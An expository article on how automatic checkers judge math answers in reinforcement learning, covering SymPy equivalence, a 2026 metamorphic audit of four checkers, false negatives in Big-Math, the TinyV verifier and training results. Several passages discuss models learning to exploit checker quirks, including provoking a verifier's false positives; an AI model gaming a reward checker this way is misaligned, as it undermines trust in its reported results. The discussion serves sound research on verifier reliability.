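The numbers √(3 + 2√2) and 1 + √2 are equal, though they look different, because both are positive and the square of the second is 1 + 2√2 + 2, or 3 + 2√2. A checker can parse both easily and compare them in two ways. It can use SymPy, which includes a routine for simplifying roots inside roots, according to *SymPy* (2017), the project's description of the library. It can also convert both numbers to decimals, which begin 2.41421. Comparing decimals is usually enough for expressions without variables.

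Whether two answers containing variables are equal can depend on assumptions about those variables. SymPy treats a symbol as a complex number unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so it doesn't reduce √(t²) to t, which would be wrong for t = −2. The two are equal if t is positive, but that condition is stated in the question, and a parser that receives only the answers creates t without it.

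Sometimes two unequal expressions are both correct answers. For example, sin²x and −cos²x differ by sin²x + cos²x, which is 1 for every x, but both have the derivative 2 sin x cos x, or sin 2x. Both are therefore correct if the problem is to find an antiderivative of sin 2x. Only sin²x is correct if the antiderivative must be zero at x = 0, or if the problem is to simplify 1 − cos²x.

The checker parses both answers and correctly finds that the two functions differ, but the question required only that their derivatives agree. It could differentiate both answers before comparing them, but it should do so only for antiderivative questions, since otherwise it would accept x + 5 as a match for x. Adding the customary "+ C" to both answers doesn't help a checker that subtracts one from the other, because the C cancels and the difference is still 1.

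### Three failures from the Principia paper

Published examples of failures on complex answers often come with a diagnosis, and the diagnosis can be wrong even when the failure is real. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, introduce Principia, a collection of training and test problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. In early experiments, they found checkers built on SymPy fragile. They print three pairs to illustrate failures that they often saw. In the last pair, R is short for 2t²/(1 − t²), a factor that both answers contain:

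| Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| $f_{UV}(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+v^2}\mathrm{e}^{-\frac{u}{2}},\ u>0,\ v\in\mathbb{R}$ | $f_{UV}(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi(v^2+1)}e^{-u/2}\ \text{for } u>0,\ v\in\mathbb{R}$ |
| $-4n\mathrm{i}$ | $-4in$ |
| The generating function is $R\prod_{n\ge 1}\frac{1}{1-t^n}$ | $R\prod_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{1-t^m}$ |

The answers in each row are equivalent. For the probability density in the top row, Aggarwal and colleagues write that SymPy fails to match the answers because the terms are in a different order, the constant 2π is written separately, and −u/2 is written differently. For −4ni, they attribute the failure to the reversed order of n and i and the different LaTeX codes for i.

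Order is unlikely to cause the misjudgment in either case. SymPy puts the terms of a sum and the factors of a product into a consistent order, whatever order the user typed, as SymPy's *Advanced Expression Manipulation* explains, so it stores 1 + v² and v² + 1 as the same object. It has no separate operation for division, and it gathers the rational numbers in a product into a single factor, so both ways of writing −u/2 become −1/2 times u.

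A programmer can, however, switch off this automatic tidying with the setting `evaluate=False`, and some LaTeX parsers do. The parsed forms of 1 + x and x + 1 then keep their original order, and SymPy's `==` operator reports them as different. But SymPy can still tidy the expression when a later calculation uses it. A difference in order might therefore make a structural test fail, but the subtraction that usually follows would normally still give zero.

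For the density, the text around the formula is a more likely cause. Each answer lists an equation and two conditions, and the model's version also contains the word "for". A parser might split these lists differently, or fail on one of them. Another possible cause, which Aggarwal and colleagues don't mention for this pair, is the letter e, which is upright in the reference answer and italic in the model's. If a parser reads one as the number 2.718… and the other as an unknown called e, SymPy compares two different formulas. An easy test of these explanations would be to delete the conditions and the word "for" from both answers and run the checker again. If order were the cause, the checker would still reject the pair.

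The explanation for −4ni is only partly convincing, because the order of the factors shouldn't matter, but the two codes for i could cause an error during parsing. SymPy's imaginary unit is a capital `I`, so the parser has to convert both codes to it. If it converts only one, the other becomes an ordinary variable. A plain-text parser could also fail on `-4in` because `in` is a reserved word in Python.

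The generating function is different because Aggarwal and colleagues identify at least one real comparison problem. They cite the introductory words, the two styles of product and the change of letter from n to m. A clean-up rule could remove the words. The subscript n ≥ 1, with no upper limit, might make a parser fail, because the newer of SymPy's LaTeX parsers supports sums and products only with simple conditions, such as k = 0 below the sign and n above it. But the change of letter would still be a problem even if a person entered both products by hand. SymPy leaves a product it can't compute unevaluated, and its `==` compares structure, including names, so the checker has to treat n and m as placeholders, as with f(x) = cx and f(t) = kt.

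How a developer should respond to these failures depends on their cause. If the cause is attached text or an upright letter, a few clean-up rules or a clearer instruction to the model might recover many of the rejected answers. But SymPy would be a poor basis for checking complex answers if it couldn't recognise reordered terms.

### Evaluating at random points

When simplification fails, a checker can substitute random numbers for the variables and compare the results. SymPy's `equals` method does this, and the SymPy tutorial uses it to show that cos²x − sin²x equals cos 2x. On the mailing list of Maxima, another algebra system, Richard F. (2018) calls the approach a heuristic.

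Comparing two answers at random values of x works well for ordinary expressions. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 can agree at no more than 10 values of x, so a random value will almost certainly reveal the difference. Piecewise functions are riskier, because if two of them differ only at x = 0, or only on a very short interval, random points will probably miss the difference.

The checker also has to choose test points that cover the problem's domain without going outside it. If t must be positive, √(t²) and t are equivalent, but a test at t = −2 gives 2 and −2, so the checker wrongly rejects the match. If t can be any real number, a checker that tests only positive values wrongly accepts t as a match for |t|.

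Rounding can also hide differences. *SymPy* gives the example of cos(e⁻¹⁰⁰) − 1, which is about −7 × 10⁻⁸⁸. If a program rounds the cosine to 25 digits before subtracting, it gets exactly 0. SymPy avoids this when it evaluates the whole expression at once, because it then raises its working precision as needed.

The `equals` method can also be inconclusive. According to SymPy's *Development Tips*, it returns `False` if it establishes that the difference between two expressions isn't zero, and `None` if it can't establish whether the difference is zero. An ordinary Python condition treats `None` as false, so the checker will reject every inconclusive pair unless a programmer handles `None` separately.

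Testing at random points doesn't help with arbitrary constants unless the checker first matches the constants in the two answers. If it gives c and k different random values, cx and kx will disagree. For antiderivatives, the checker can instead evaluate the difference between the two answers at several points and accept if the result is always the same number. For sin²x and −cos²x, the difference is 1 each time.

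For generating functions, comparing coefficients makes more sense. Richard F. mentions Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of powers, as another heuristic. Both answers in the Principia example expand to 2t² + 2t³ + 6t⁴ + 8t⁵ + ⋯. If the first 30 coefficients agreed, that would be strong evidence that the answers match, though not a proof.

### Comparing solutions within a window

A checker can reduce an infinite family of solutions to a finite list by keeping only those in a chosen interval. All three answers to cos 2x = 0 give π/4, 3π/4, 5π/4 and 7π/4 in the interval from 0 up to 2π. The incomplete answer π/4 + nπ gives only π/4 and 5π/4, so the checker rejects it.

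The window has to be long enough. Between 0 and π/2, the incomplete answer and the complete one both give only π/4, so the checker would accept the wrong answer. If both families repeat with a common period, a window one period long is sufficient because the same pattern continues forever. Otherwise, no finite window can guarantee that the families are equal. For example, the multiples of π and the nonnegative multiples of π agree from 0 to 50, but only the first family includes −π.

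SymPy can't always produce the finite list. In *when do imagesets and intersections resolve to finite sets?*, Hartman (2021) asked SymPy's mailing list about two similar equations. Restricting the solutions of sin x = 0 to the interval from 2 to 50 gave the 15 multiples of π from π to 15π. For sin √x = 0, SymPy returned an unevaluated expression, although the only solutions in that interval are π² and 4π². A respondent traced the failure to an inner step that intersects two infinite sets.

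A checker could avoid this by trying values of n from −100 to 100 and keeping the members that fall inside the window. It would then have to compare decimals within the usual tolerance and make sure it had tried enough values of n to find every member in the window.

### Prescribing the answer format

It is often simpler to specify the form of the answer in the question. One MATH problem that Zhang and colleagues reproduce asks for the point (1, −1, −6) in cylindrical coordinates, which give a distance r from the vertical axis, an angle θ and a height z. The question requires r > 0 and 0 ≤ θ < 2π. Without these conditions, (√2, −π/4, −6) and (−√2, 3π/4, −6) would both be correct. With them, only (√2, 7π/4, −6) is correct, and the checker can compare coordinate by coordinate. However, the model wrote the coordinates as decimals, and the MATH and ToRA graders rejected its answer. Even when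 a format rule leaves only one correct answer, the checker must still recognise different ways of writing its parts.

The same approach works for some families. A question could ask for the answer to cos 2x = 0 in the form a + nb, with n any integer and 0 ≤ a < b. Then a must be π/4 and b must be π/2. But the solutions of sin x = 1/2 are π/6 + 2nπ and 5π/6 + 2nπ, which aren't equally spaced, so they don't fit into one such formula and the problem would need a different instruction.

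For other questions, the instruction gives away most of the answer. Telling the model to write its solution as f(x) = cx would reveal that every solution is a straight line through the origin. Asking for A cosh x + B sinh x would likewise reveal the form of the general solution to y″ = y. Some dataset builders reword problems so that the answer is an integer, which makes checking easy but changes the task.

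Format rules also make the score partly a measure of how well a model follows instructions. The grader in *math grader* requires fractions in lowest terms and doesn't accept integers written as decimals, so it would reject 2/4 for 1/2 and 5.0 for 5. That is fair if the question stated the rule, but a model can't know about a rule that exists only in the checker's code.

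## A 2026 audit of four checkers

To measure how often each kind of failure occurs, researchers usually have people grade model responses, which is slow and, for complicated answers, unreliable. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (September 2026), Xin avoided human grading by starting from the reference answers.

Xin rewrote each reference answer in ways that can't change its meaning and had a checker compare each rewrite with the original. For example, if the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, one rewrite adds a full stop and another uses `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. Any rejection must therefore be a false negative. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the correct output for an input but know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare.

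The audit used 4,990 reference answers and 43 rewrites in 14 groups. Many rewrites suit only some answers, since a fraction has no members to reorder, so there were 31,266 equivalent pairs, or about six per answer. Together with other tests, such as deliberately wrong numbers, this produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

- Math-Verify 0.9.0, set to look only for LaTeX;
- the same version of Math-Verify, set to look only for plain expressions such as `1/2`;
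- a text-only checker, much like the 2021 MATH grader;
- a SymPy cascade, Xin's reference design, which allows a numerical margin of 0.01%.

Xin counted crashes separately from rejections. Developers need to know which occurred, because a better comparison rule won't fix a program that crashes before applying it. Some checkers had similar overall error rates but failed in different ways, one mostly by rejecting answers and another mostly by not returning a verdict.

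### Acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2%

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent pairs. The lowest rate appears to be that of Math-Verify's plain-expression setting, which rejected all 2,062 pairs with an unreduced fraction and 93.8% of the pairs in another group of fraction rewrites. Because this setting isn't designed to read LaTeX, Xin classed both groups as outside its stated scope and didn't count the rejections as defects.

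The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, so reporting only a checker's name is not enough. Most users don't choose between these settings, however, because *Math-Verify* combines them by default. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a reinforcement learning library, uses both for the model's answer and only LaTeX for the reference answer. Xin's figures don't include the error rate of either combination.

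A checker's behavior can also depend on its version. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a family of open reasoning models, mentions that some details of Math-Verify differed between the releases the team tried.

The text-only checker and the SymPy cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs that both judged. This rate excludes all 634 pairs containing sets, because the cascade returned no verdict on them. The text-only checker rejected them all, so neither checker could give a model credit for a rewritten set. Overall, the cascade returned a verdict on 27,299 of the 31,266 pairs, so it could have accepted at most 87.3% of them.

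One of these two simple checkers, not Math-Verify, had the highest acceptance rate. The Skywork team reached a different ranking when it examined real solutions by hand. It found more false positives and more false negatives with the original MATH grader than with Math-Verify, and built its own checker around Math-Verify, though it noted that Math-Verify could still fail on problems with several answers. Both rankings can be right, because a text-only checker does well on a test made up largely of extra spaces and full stops, which its clean-up rules are designed to remove.

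Xin kept a further set of tests apart from the equivalent pairs, because the right verdict depends on what the checker expects to receive. The table shows how often three of the checkers accepted these inputs:

| Form of the answer | Tests | Math-Verify, plain | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a box | 19,952 | 8.0% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| After "The answer is" | 9,980 | 28.2% | 39.6% | 48.9% |
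| With a unit | 2,782 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| In scientific notation | 326 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With a percent sign | 20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Xin describes these as undocumented differences between the checkers, not defects. The text-only checker, for instance, is meant to run after another program has removed the box. A project that copies this checker without the extraction code would reject every boxed answer.

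The percentages also depend on which rewrites Xin chose. There were almost exactly four boxed tests for each reference answer, so the 75.1% pass rate may just mean that three kinds of boxed answer nearly always passed and one nearly always failed. Adding a fifth kind that always passed would have raised the rate to about 80%.

### Off-by-one answers above 10,000

The SymPy cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numerical test accepts an answer a for a reference answer r if

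$$|a-r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|.$$

If the model's answer is too large by one, the left-hand side is 1, and the right-hand side reaches 1 when r is 10,000. The cascade accepted none of the off-by-one answers when r was below 10,000 and all of them when r was 10,000 or more.

Suppose a problem asks how many ways there are to choose 6 people from 17. The answer is 12,376 and the margin is about 1.24, so a model that misses one case and answers 12,375 gets full credit. A reference answer of one million would match any answer within 100 of it.

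The grader for Qwen2.5-Math allows the same 0.01% margin, so it probably makes the same mistake. A margin makes sense for a rounded decimal but not for a count. A checker could avoid the problem by requiring an exact match whenever both answers are whole numbers.

### Where the 94% figure came from

Before Xin's audit, the usual figure for this kind of failure came from Hugging Face's evaluation guidebook. Hugging Face compared each reference answer in MATH with itself in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. The harness, which parsed the answers with SymPy, accepted only about 94% of them.

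If a checker can't match a reference answer to an identical copy, no response to that problem can pass. A model that solved every problem would therefore have scored about 94%.

The guidebook gives three strings that SymPy couldn't parse: a fraction, a union of two intervals, and the half-open interval [0, 1), where the parser expected a closing square bracket. The guidebook attributes the failures to SymPy's inability to parse some correct LaTeX, but the union was no longer correct LaTeX when it reached SymPy. The code for infinity, `\infty`, had become `\iny`, probably because a clean-up rule deleted the letters "ft" as an abbreviation for feet. SymPy correctly rejected that string, so a better parser wouldn't have helped.

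Hugging Face considered rewriting the grammar but added text comparisons instead. The scores of the 25 models it lists rose by 2.0 to 3.1 points. This is roughly the rise we would expect if 6% of the problems had been impossible to pass and the models could solve about 40% of them, since 40% of 6 points is 2.4.

Xin objects that the 94% figure applies to one implementation, not to mathematical checking in general. The tests also differ, since Hugging Face compared each answer with an exact copy, while Xin compared it with a rewritten version, which is harder to match. An acceptance rate of 95.2% in Xin's audit is therefore not a one-point improvement on the guidebook's result.

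### Spaces, full stops and the mix of tests

Xin's most quoted finding is that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures within scope for Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites the figure as evidence that many checker errors come from configuration. The figure seems to imply that developers could fix nearly all of these failures by trimming strings, and that sets and other complex forms hardly matter.

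But whitespace and punctuation also supplied half of the tests, 15,704 of the 31,266 pairs. The rejection rates give a different picture. The number of rejections in each row, and everything in the last row, follow from the published percentages:

| Group | Pairs | Rejections | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | 15,704 | about 5,840 | 37.2% |
| Sets | 634 | about 240 | 37.5% |
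| Everything else | 14,928 | about 200 | about 1.4% |

Math-Verify was just as likely to reject a rewritten set as an answer with altered spacing or punctuation. The whitespace and punctuation group had 25 times as many pairs as the set group, so it produced about 25 times as many failures. If Xin had included as many set pairs as whitespace and punctuation pairs, then at the same rejection rates, whitespace and punctuation would have caused 49% of the failures instead of 93%.

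The mix of tests is only part of the explanation. If every group had failed at the same rate, whitespace and punctuation would have caused only 50% of the failures. This setting handled most of the other rewrites, such as fractions and roots, far better than a stray full stop. The audit therefore points to weaknesses in both formatting and sets, though the weakness in sets is not apparent from the 93.0% figure.

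Unlike Xin's figures, the 38.5% from Xu and colleagues comes from model responses. They too list spacing among the causes of error, as with `f(x) = 2 x` and `f(x)=2x`. In another example, the reference answer is a union of two intervals ending in +∞, and the model left out the plus sign. Both differences are small and concern formatting, but the answers are a function and a union of intervals, so a count that assigns each failure to either formatting or a complex answer form can't represent such cases well.

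The two weaknesses could also have different effects in training. If a checker rejects answers that end in a full stop, a model that sometimes leaves it out will earn rewards for doing so and will probably soon leave it out every time, without any change to its mathematics. No similar change would help with a checker that can't return a verdict on any set. Xin didn't train any models, so this is a prediction.

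### How the strings reached Math-Verify

Some of the whitespace failures may come from how the test program passed answers to the library. The LaTeX setting searches only inside delimiters, so the program has to wrap a bare `\frac{1}{2}` in dollar signs or a box first. CAMEL-AI's wrapper has an option that adds dollar signs to a bare answer, which is off by default.

Both Math-Verify settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when Xin added a line break or a full stop after it. According to Math-Verify's documentation, an expression between single dollar signs has to be on one line. If a program adds the line break before wrapping the answer in dollar signs, the closing dollar sign ends up on the next line, and Math-Verify may find no answer. Adding the line break after wrapping should make no difference.

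The same question arises for the full stop. A model that ends a sentence with a formula normally puts the full stop after the closing dollar sign, outside the mathematics, but a test program that wraps the rewritten string in dollar signs puts it inside. Math-Verify's documentation lists spaces and dots among the small things its clean-up corrects, but a setting called `nits` appears to control this, and Hugging Face recommends turning it off when calculating rewards.

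Xin released the rewriting code and the individual verdicts, so anyone can test this explanation by moving the added characters outside the delimiters and running the whitespace group again. If most of the rejections disappeared, the 37.2% rate would mainly reflect the test program. If they remained, real responses could be rejected too. Either way, the result would affect the comparison with sets only if the set pairs didn't have the same wrapping problem.

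### Why the audit needed synthetic sets

Set and interval notation made up only 0.1% of the answers in Xin's source collections, so a checker could reject all such answers and lower its overall acceptance rate by only 0.1 percentage points. High agreement with human graders on these collections is therefore almost no evidence that a checker can handle sets or intervals.

Xin's synthetic answers show that a checker can fail on sets, but the 37.5% rate might not hold for real answers. Synthetic answers may be tidier than a model's answers, which can include extra words, conditions or a plus-minus sign. Several of the 634 pairs can also come from the same set, so they aren't 634 independent tests.

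The 0.1% by itself is not enough to prove that dataset builders removed problems with complex answers. A count based on notation can also miss sets. The reference answer `6,-2` that Zhang and colleagues found in MATH is a set of two values written without braces, and x > 2 describes an interval without using interval notation.

Establishing exclusion would require either the builders' written rule for which answer forms they drop or a count of each form before and after filtering.

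## Correct answers marked wrong in the Big-Math dataset

Xin's audit used rewritten reference answers, so it doesn't measure how often a checker rejects correct answers written by a model. Xu and colleagues measured this on Big-Math, a large collection of reinforcement learning problems that its builders had already filtered for checkable answers. A language model answered each problem four times, and they graded the results with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker from the 2025 reinforcement learning project PRIME. The checker reads only the answer inside a box.

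Two language models then reviewed the roughly 226,000 rejected responses and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues also checked 200 cases by hand to confirm that the labels were reliable. A sample of that size would reveal a high error rate, but if only 1% of the labels were wrong, it would contain about two wrong labels.

Over 38% of the responses that Prime Verifier rejected were false negatives, though the abstract loosely describes the figure as a share of "model-generated responses". The false negatives would make up 22% of all correct answers if Prime Verifier had accepted 300,000 correct answers, and 11% if it had accepted 700,000.

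The count also depends on how the reviewing models judged correctness. They were prompted to find answers that were "essentially correct" but had been marked wrong over minor discrepancies. In all four of the prompt's worked examples, the answer under review was correct, which may have biased the reviewers towards accepting answers. Requiring both reviewers to agree has the opposite effect, because it excludes correct answers that only one of them accepted.

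### Seven classes of mismatch

Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes with 31 subclasses. The table gives one of their examples for each class:

| Class | Subclasses | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and syntax | 6 | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | 5 | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 4 | $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
| Numerical representation | 4 | 600/7 | 85.71 |
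| Language and context | 4 | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | 4 | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | 4 | … + πk | … + nπ |

Correct answers were most often marked wrong because of differences in language, formatting or notation, according to Gupta and Joshi. The classes describe how two strings differ, not what kind of object the answer is, so complex forms are spread across the table. An interval written as an inequality counts as notation, as does 1 ± √19 written as two separate numbers, while a family of solutions with a renamed constant counts as a choice of symbols. The absence of sets and lists from the top three therefore doesn't show that checkers handle sets well. Measuring how often Prime Verifier fails on intervals would require a count of all correct interval answers, including those it accepted.

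For some of these pairs, whether the answers match depends on the question. In one of the rounding examples, the reference answer is 1.27% and the model's answer is 1.3%, which is correct only if the problem allows rounding to two significant figures.

### When a whole group of rollouts fails

In the earlier example, four of the eight rollouts were correct. A checker that rejected two of those four gave the rejected pair an advantage of −0.58 and the accepted pair +1.73. If it rejects all four, the reward provides no gradient. Many versions of GRPO also have a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, and this term still affects the model but carries no information about which answers were right.

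If a checker rejected 30% of correct answers and its errors were independent, it would reject all four answers in only 0.8% of groups with four correct answers (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). But rollouts for the same problem usually have the same kind of answer, often written in the same way, so a checker that rejects one correct answer may well reject the rest.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that a group's responses are either all misjudged or all judged correctly. It was 0.66 for intervals and tuples, though only 147 groups had such answers, and about zero for answers with a unit. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustering, a correlation of 0.53 would raise the 0.8% in the example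 to about 13%. Xin acknowledges that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the form of their answers.

Xu and colleagues found that Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of prompts, but on review only 35% had no correct rollout. So for 15% of all prompts, or three in ten of those with every rollout marked wrong, the model had found the right answer at least once and received no reward for it.

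Better rules may not recover these prompts. Xin compared four rule-based checkers, from exact text matching to one that parses fractions and ignores the order of elements in a set. The share of groups in which every rollout got the same reward fell only from 67.0% to 64.8%. However, few of those problems had intervals or tuples, and these shares also include groups in which every answer was right, so they aren't directly comparable with the 50% and 35%.

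### Slower learning or a worse final model?

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that false negatives slow learning. Let π_k be the model after k training steps. They define its step-wise learnability as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k-1} \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model before and after the step. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so a larger value means that the step changed the model more. According to the theorem, every step has greater learnability with correct rewards than with rewards that contain false negatives.

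The result assumes that each update reaches the exact optimum of the GRPO objective, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the model's chance of solving the problem rises at every step, but by less than a factor of two. The proof treats the gap in success rate between the two training runs as equal at consecutive steps, although one would expect the gap to grow if one run learns faster. The 2025 proof also differentiates a ratio to show that it always increases, but drops the second-derivative terms without showing that they don't affect the conclusion. Even if the theorem holds, it only describes how far the model moves in one step, not its eventual accuracy.

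Experiments give better evidence about the final result. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can determine with certainty. They then made the checker reject correct responses containing `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. The models had often used this code when trained with an accurate checker. They first learned to avoid it, then learned the arithmetic, and reached about the same final reward as with accurate checking.

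This supports the earlier prediction that a model can adapt to a checker that rejects full stops. The same is probably true of many of the formatting errors in Big-Math. A model that writes k < −5 could in principle learn to write (−∞, −5), but only if it sometimes does so already and gets a reward for it. If the checker rejects every version of the answer, the model has no accepted form to learn. Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding from the same experiments that false negatives covering a whole domain made training level off early.

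### A small model that reviews rejections

To recover the lost rewards, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a checker based on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, and outputs True or False. Some training examples came from the reviewed Big-Math rejections. For the rest, a much larger Qwen model wrote alternative versions of reference answers, and language models checked them. This gave 638,000 examples, from which Xu and colleagues drew a balanced set of 159,000.

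By default, TinyV is an add-on to Prime Verifier and runs only when Prime Verifier's rules reject an answer, so the two form a hybrid checker. TinyV adds about 6% to the computation needed for training. A variant that writes out an analysis before giving a verdict produced similar results, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

The code also has a mode that uses TinyV without the rule-based checker. In either mode, the user has to add `_tinyv` to the name of the data source. Otherwise, the program uses only the rule-based checker, and training is exposed to the errors that TinyV is meant to correct.

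Because TinyV is an add-on, it can reverse a false negative but not a false positive, and it adds a false positive whenever it accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported. Of the 226,000 rejections in Big-Math, about 139,000 were justified. If TinyV wrongly accepted 5% of those, it would reward about 7,000 wrong answers while recovering up to 87,000 correct ones. That is a good trade if the mistakes are random, but a worse one if the model being trained can learn to provoke them, because Egashira and colleagues found that even rare false positives can become common enough to ruin training.

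### HardVerify-Math

Most mathematics benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with answers that are hard to check. Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer to each problem. The set includes 125 problems from Big-Math, 115 from an Olympiad benchmark and 10 from the MATH test set.

Some of these answers have simple forms. One problem asks which shows the correct time more often, a stopped clock or one that is a minute slow. The reference answer is a full sentence, and Prime Verifier rejected the single word "stopped". In another problem, the reference answer is 6.46, and Prime Verifier rejected the exact value, 84/13 days.

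Checkers also differ in how many correct answers to these problems they accept. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkers on 750 responses to the benchmark. Math-Verify accepted 38.6% of the correct answers when called directly, while the version built into the verl library accepted 68.4%. A stricter verl function accepted 10.1%.

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train two base models on 5,000 Big-Math problems, once with TinyV as an add-on and once with Prime Verifier alone. They chose problems that were fairly difficult and known to produce false negatives, so the benefit of TinyV is probably larger here than on a typical dataset. A third run used Prime Verifier and 5,000 random problems from DeepScaleR, a 2025 training set of competition problems, mostly with short numerical answers. A language model scored HardVerify-Math,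 while Prime Verifier scored the other benchmarks. All scores are percentages:

| Base model | Training data and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math, TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 |
| | Big-Math, Prime Verifier | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 |
| | DeepScaleR, Prime Verifier | 53.01 | 72.60 | 38.55 | 32.54 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math, TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 |
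| | Big-Math, Prime Verifier | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 |
| | DeepScaleR, Prime Verifier | 55.82 | 78.00 | 56.63 | 36.11 |

With the training problems held fixed, TinyV raised the HardVerify-Math score by 10.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average gains on the other three benchmarks were much smaller, at 0.2 and 1.6 points respectively. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 problems, so with TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B solved one fewer AMC problem and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four more.

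The choice of scorer may hide part of the benefit. A model trained with Prime Verifier has learned to write answers that Prime Verifier accepts, while training with TinyV encourages this less. The 115 Olympiad problems in HardVerify-Math come from the same source as the Olympiad column. A correct answer to one of them could be marked right on HardVerify-Math and wrong in the Olympiad column.

### Does easily checked data leave models unprepared?

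Xu and colleagues believe DeepScaleR scores low on HardVerify-Math because its simple, clean answers leave a model unprepared for complicated ones. If they are right, excluding problems with complex answers from training data makes a model worse at such problems, even when the checker grades every remaining problem correctly.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best run scores 15.7 points higher than the DeepScaleR run, but 10.0 of those points come from changing the checker on the same problems, and only 5.6 come from changing the dataset while keeping Prime Verifier. Judging from the percentages, the language model scored 249 problems, so 5.6 points is a difference of 14 problems. Chance could account for a gap of about four points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows a similar gap of 6.8 points, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

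Answer form is not the only possible explanation. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, so the models trained on Big-Math were tested partly on problems from the same collection. Xu and colleagues used different difficulty ranges to separate the training and test problems, but problems from one collection can still share topics, wording and conventions for writing answers. Scores on the 125 benchmark problems from other sources would show how much these similarities affect the results.

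The training sets also differ in difficulty. The Big-Math problems were chosen because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each one 5% to 20% of the time, while the DeepScaleR problems were sampled at random. A lower score after training on DeepScaleR could therefore reflect problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, regardless of the form of their answers.

DeepScaleR did not do consistently worse on the other benchmarks either. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it had the highest AMC score of the three runs, and its average over the three ordinary benchmarks was 56.9, the same as TinyV's and 1.6 points above Big-Math with Prime Verifier. The MATH500 scores need particular caution because this model's training data probably included the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the model, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared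 with 3.8% for a Llama model.

Tao and colleagues provide a better controlled comparison, because all their training problems came from one collection, OpenMathReasoning. They generated answers to these problems and ran verl's version of Math-Verify on them. They put 2,000 problems whose answers passed into an "easy-to-verify" set and 2,000 whose answers failed into a "hard-to-verify" set. A mixed set had 1,000 of each kind. They then trained Qwen3-4B on each set, using either the rule-based checker or a language model as the source of rewards. Before this training, the model scored 50.8% on HardVerify-Math. Afterwards it scored:

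| Training problems | Rule-based checker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| Hard to verify | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| Mixed | 62.4% | 68.8% |

Training only on easily checked problems improved the score by 10 to 17 points, so these problems do prepare a model for some of HardVerify-Math. Adding the harder-to-check problems raised the score by about one more point. Training on the harder-to-check problems alone gave the lowest score with either checker, so the rules' inability to reward correct answers can't fully explain that result.

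However, a checker can also reject an answer because it is wrong. The "hard-to-verify" set must therefore contain many problems that were too difficult for the model that generated the answers, and perhaps some with wrong reference answers. Training on such problems could produce poor results even if complex answer forms were useful practice. To isolate the effect of answer form, an experiment would have to compare problems with simple and complex answers that match in difficulty and source, using a checker that can grade both.

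## Rule-based and model-based checkers compared in training

A language model can often recognize that x > 2 and (2, ∞) are the same answer, so it could in principle grade simple and complex forms alike. It also makes mistakes that a rule-based checker would not, and those mistakes might matter more in training. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker by grading a fixed collection of answers with each, then using them to train models. They first posted the study, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (also circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*), in May 2025 and revised it in 2026.

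### Three rule-based checkers on short answers

The fixed collection draws 1,000 problems from each of four training sets: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. Four models supplied the responses, two that show brief working and two that reason at length, for a total of 8,000 examples. Given the question, GPT-4o judged whether each model answer matched the reference answer. Two people graded 200 of the examples to test these labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

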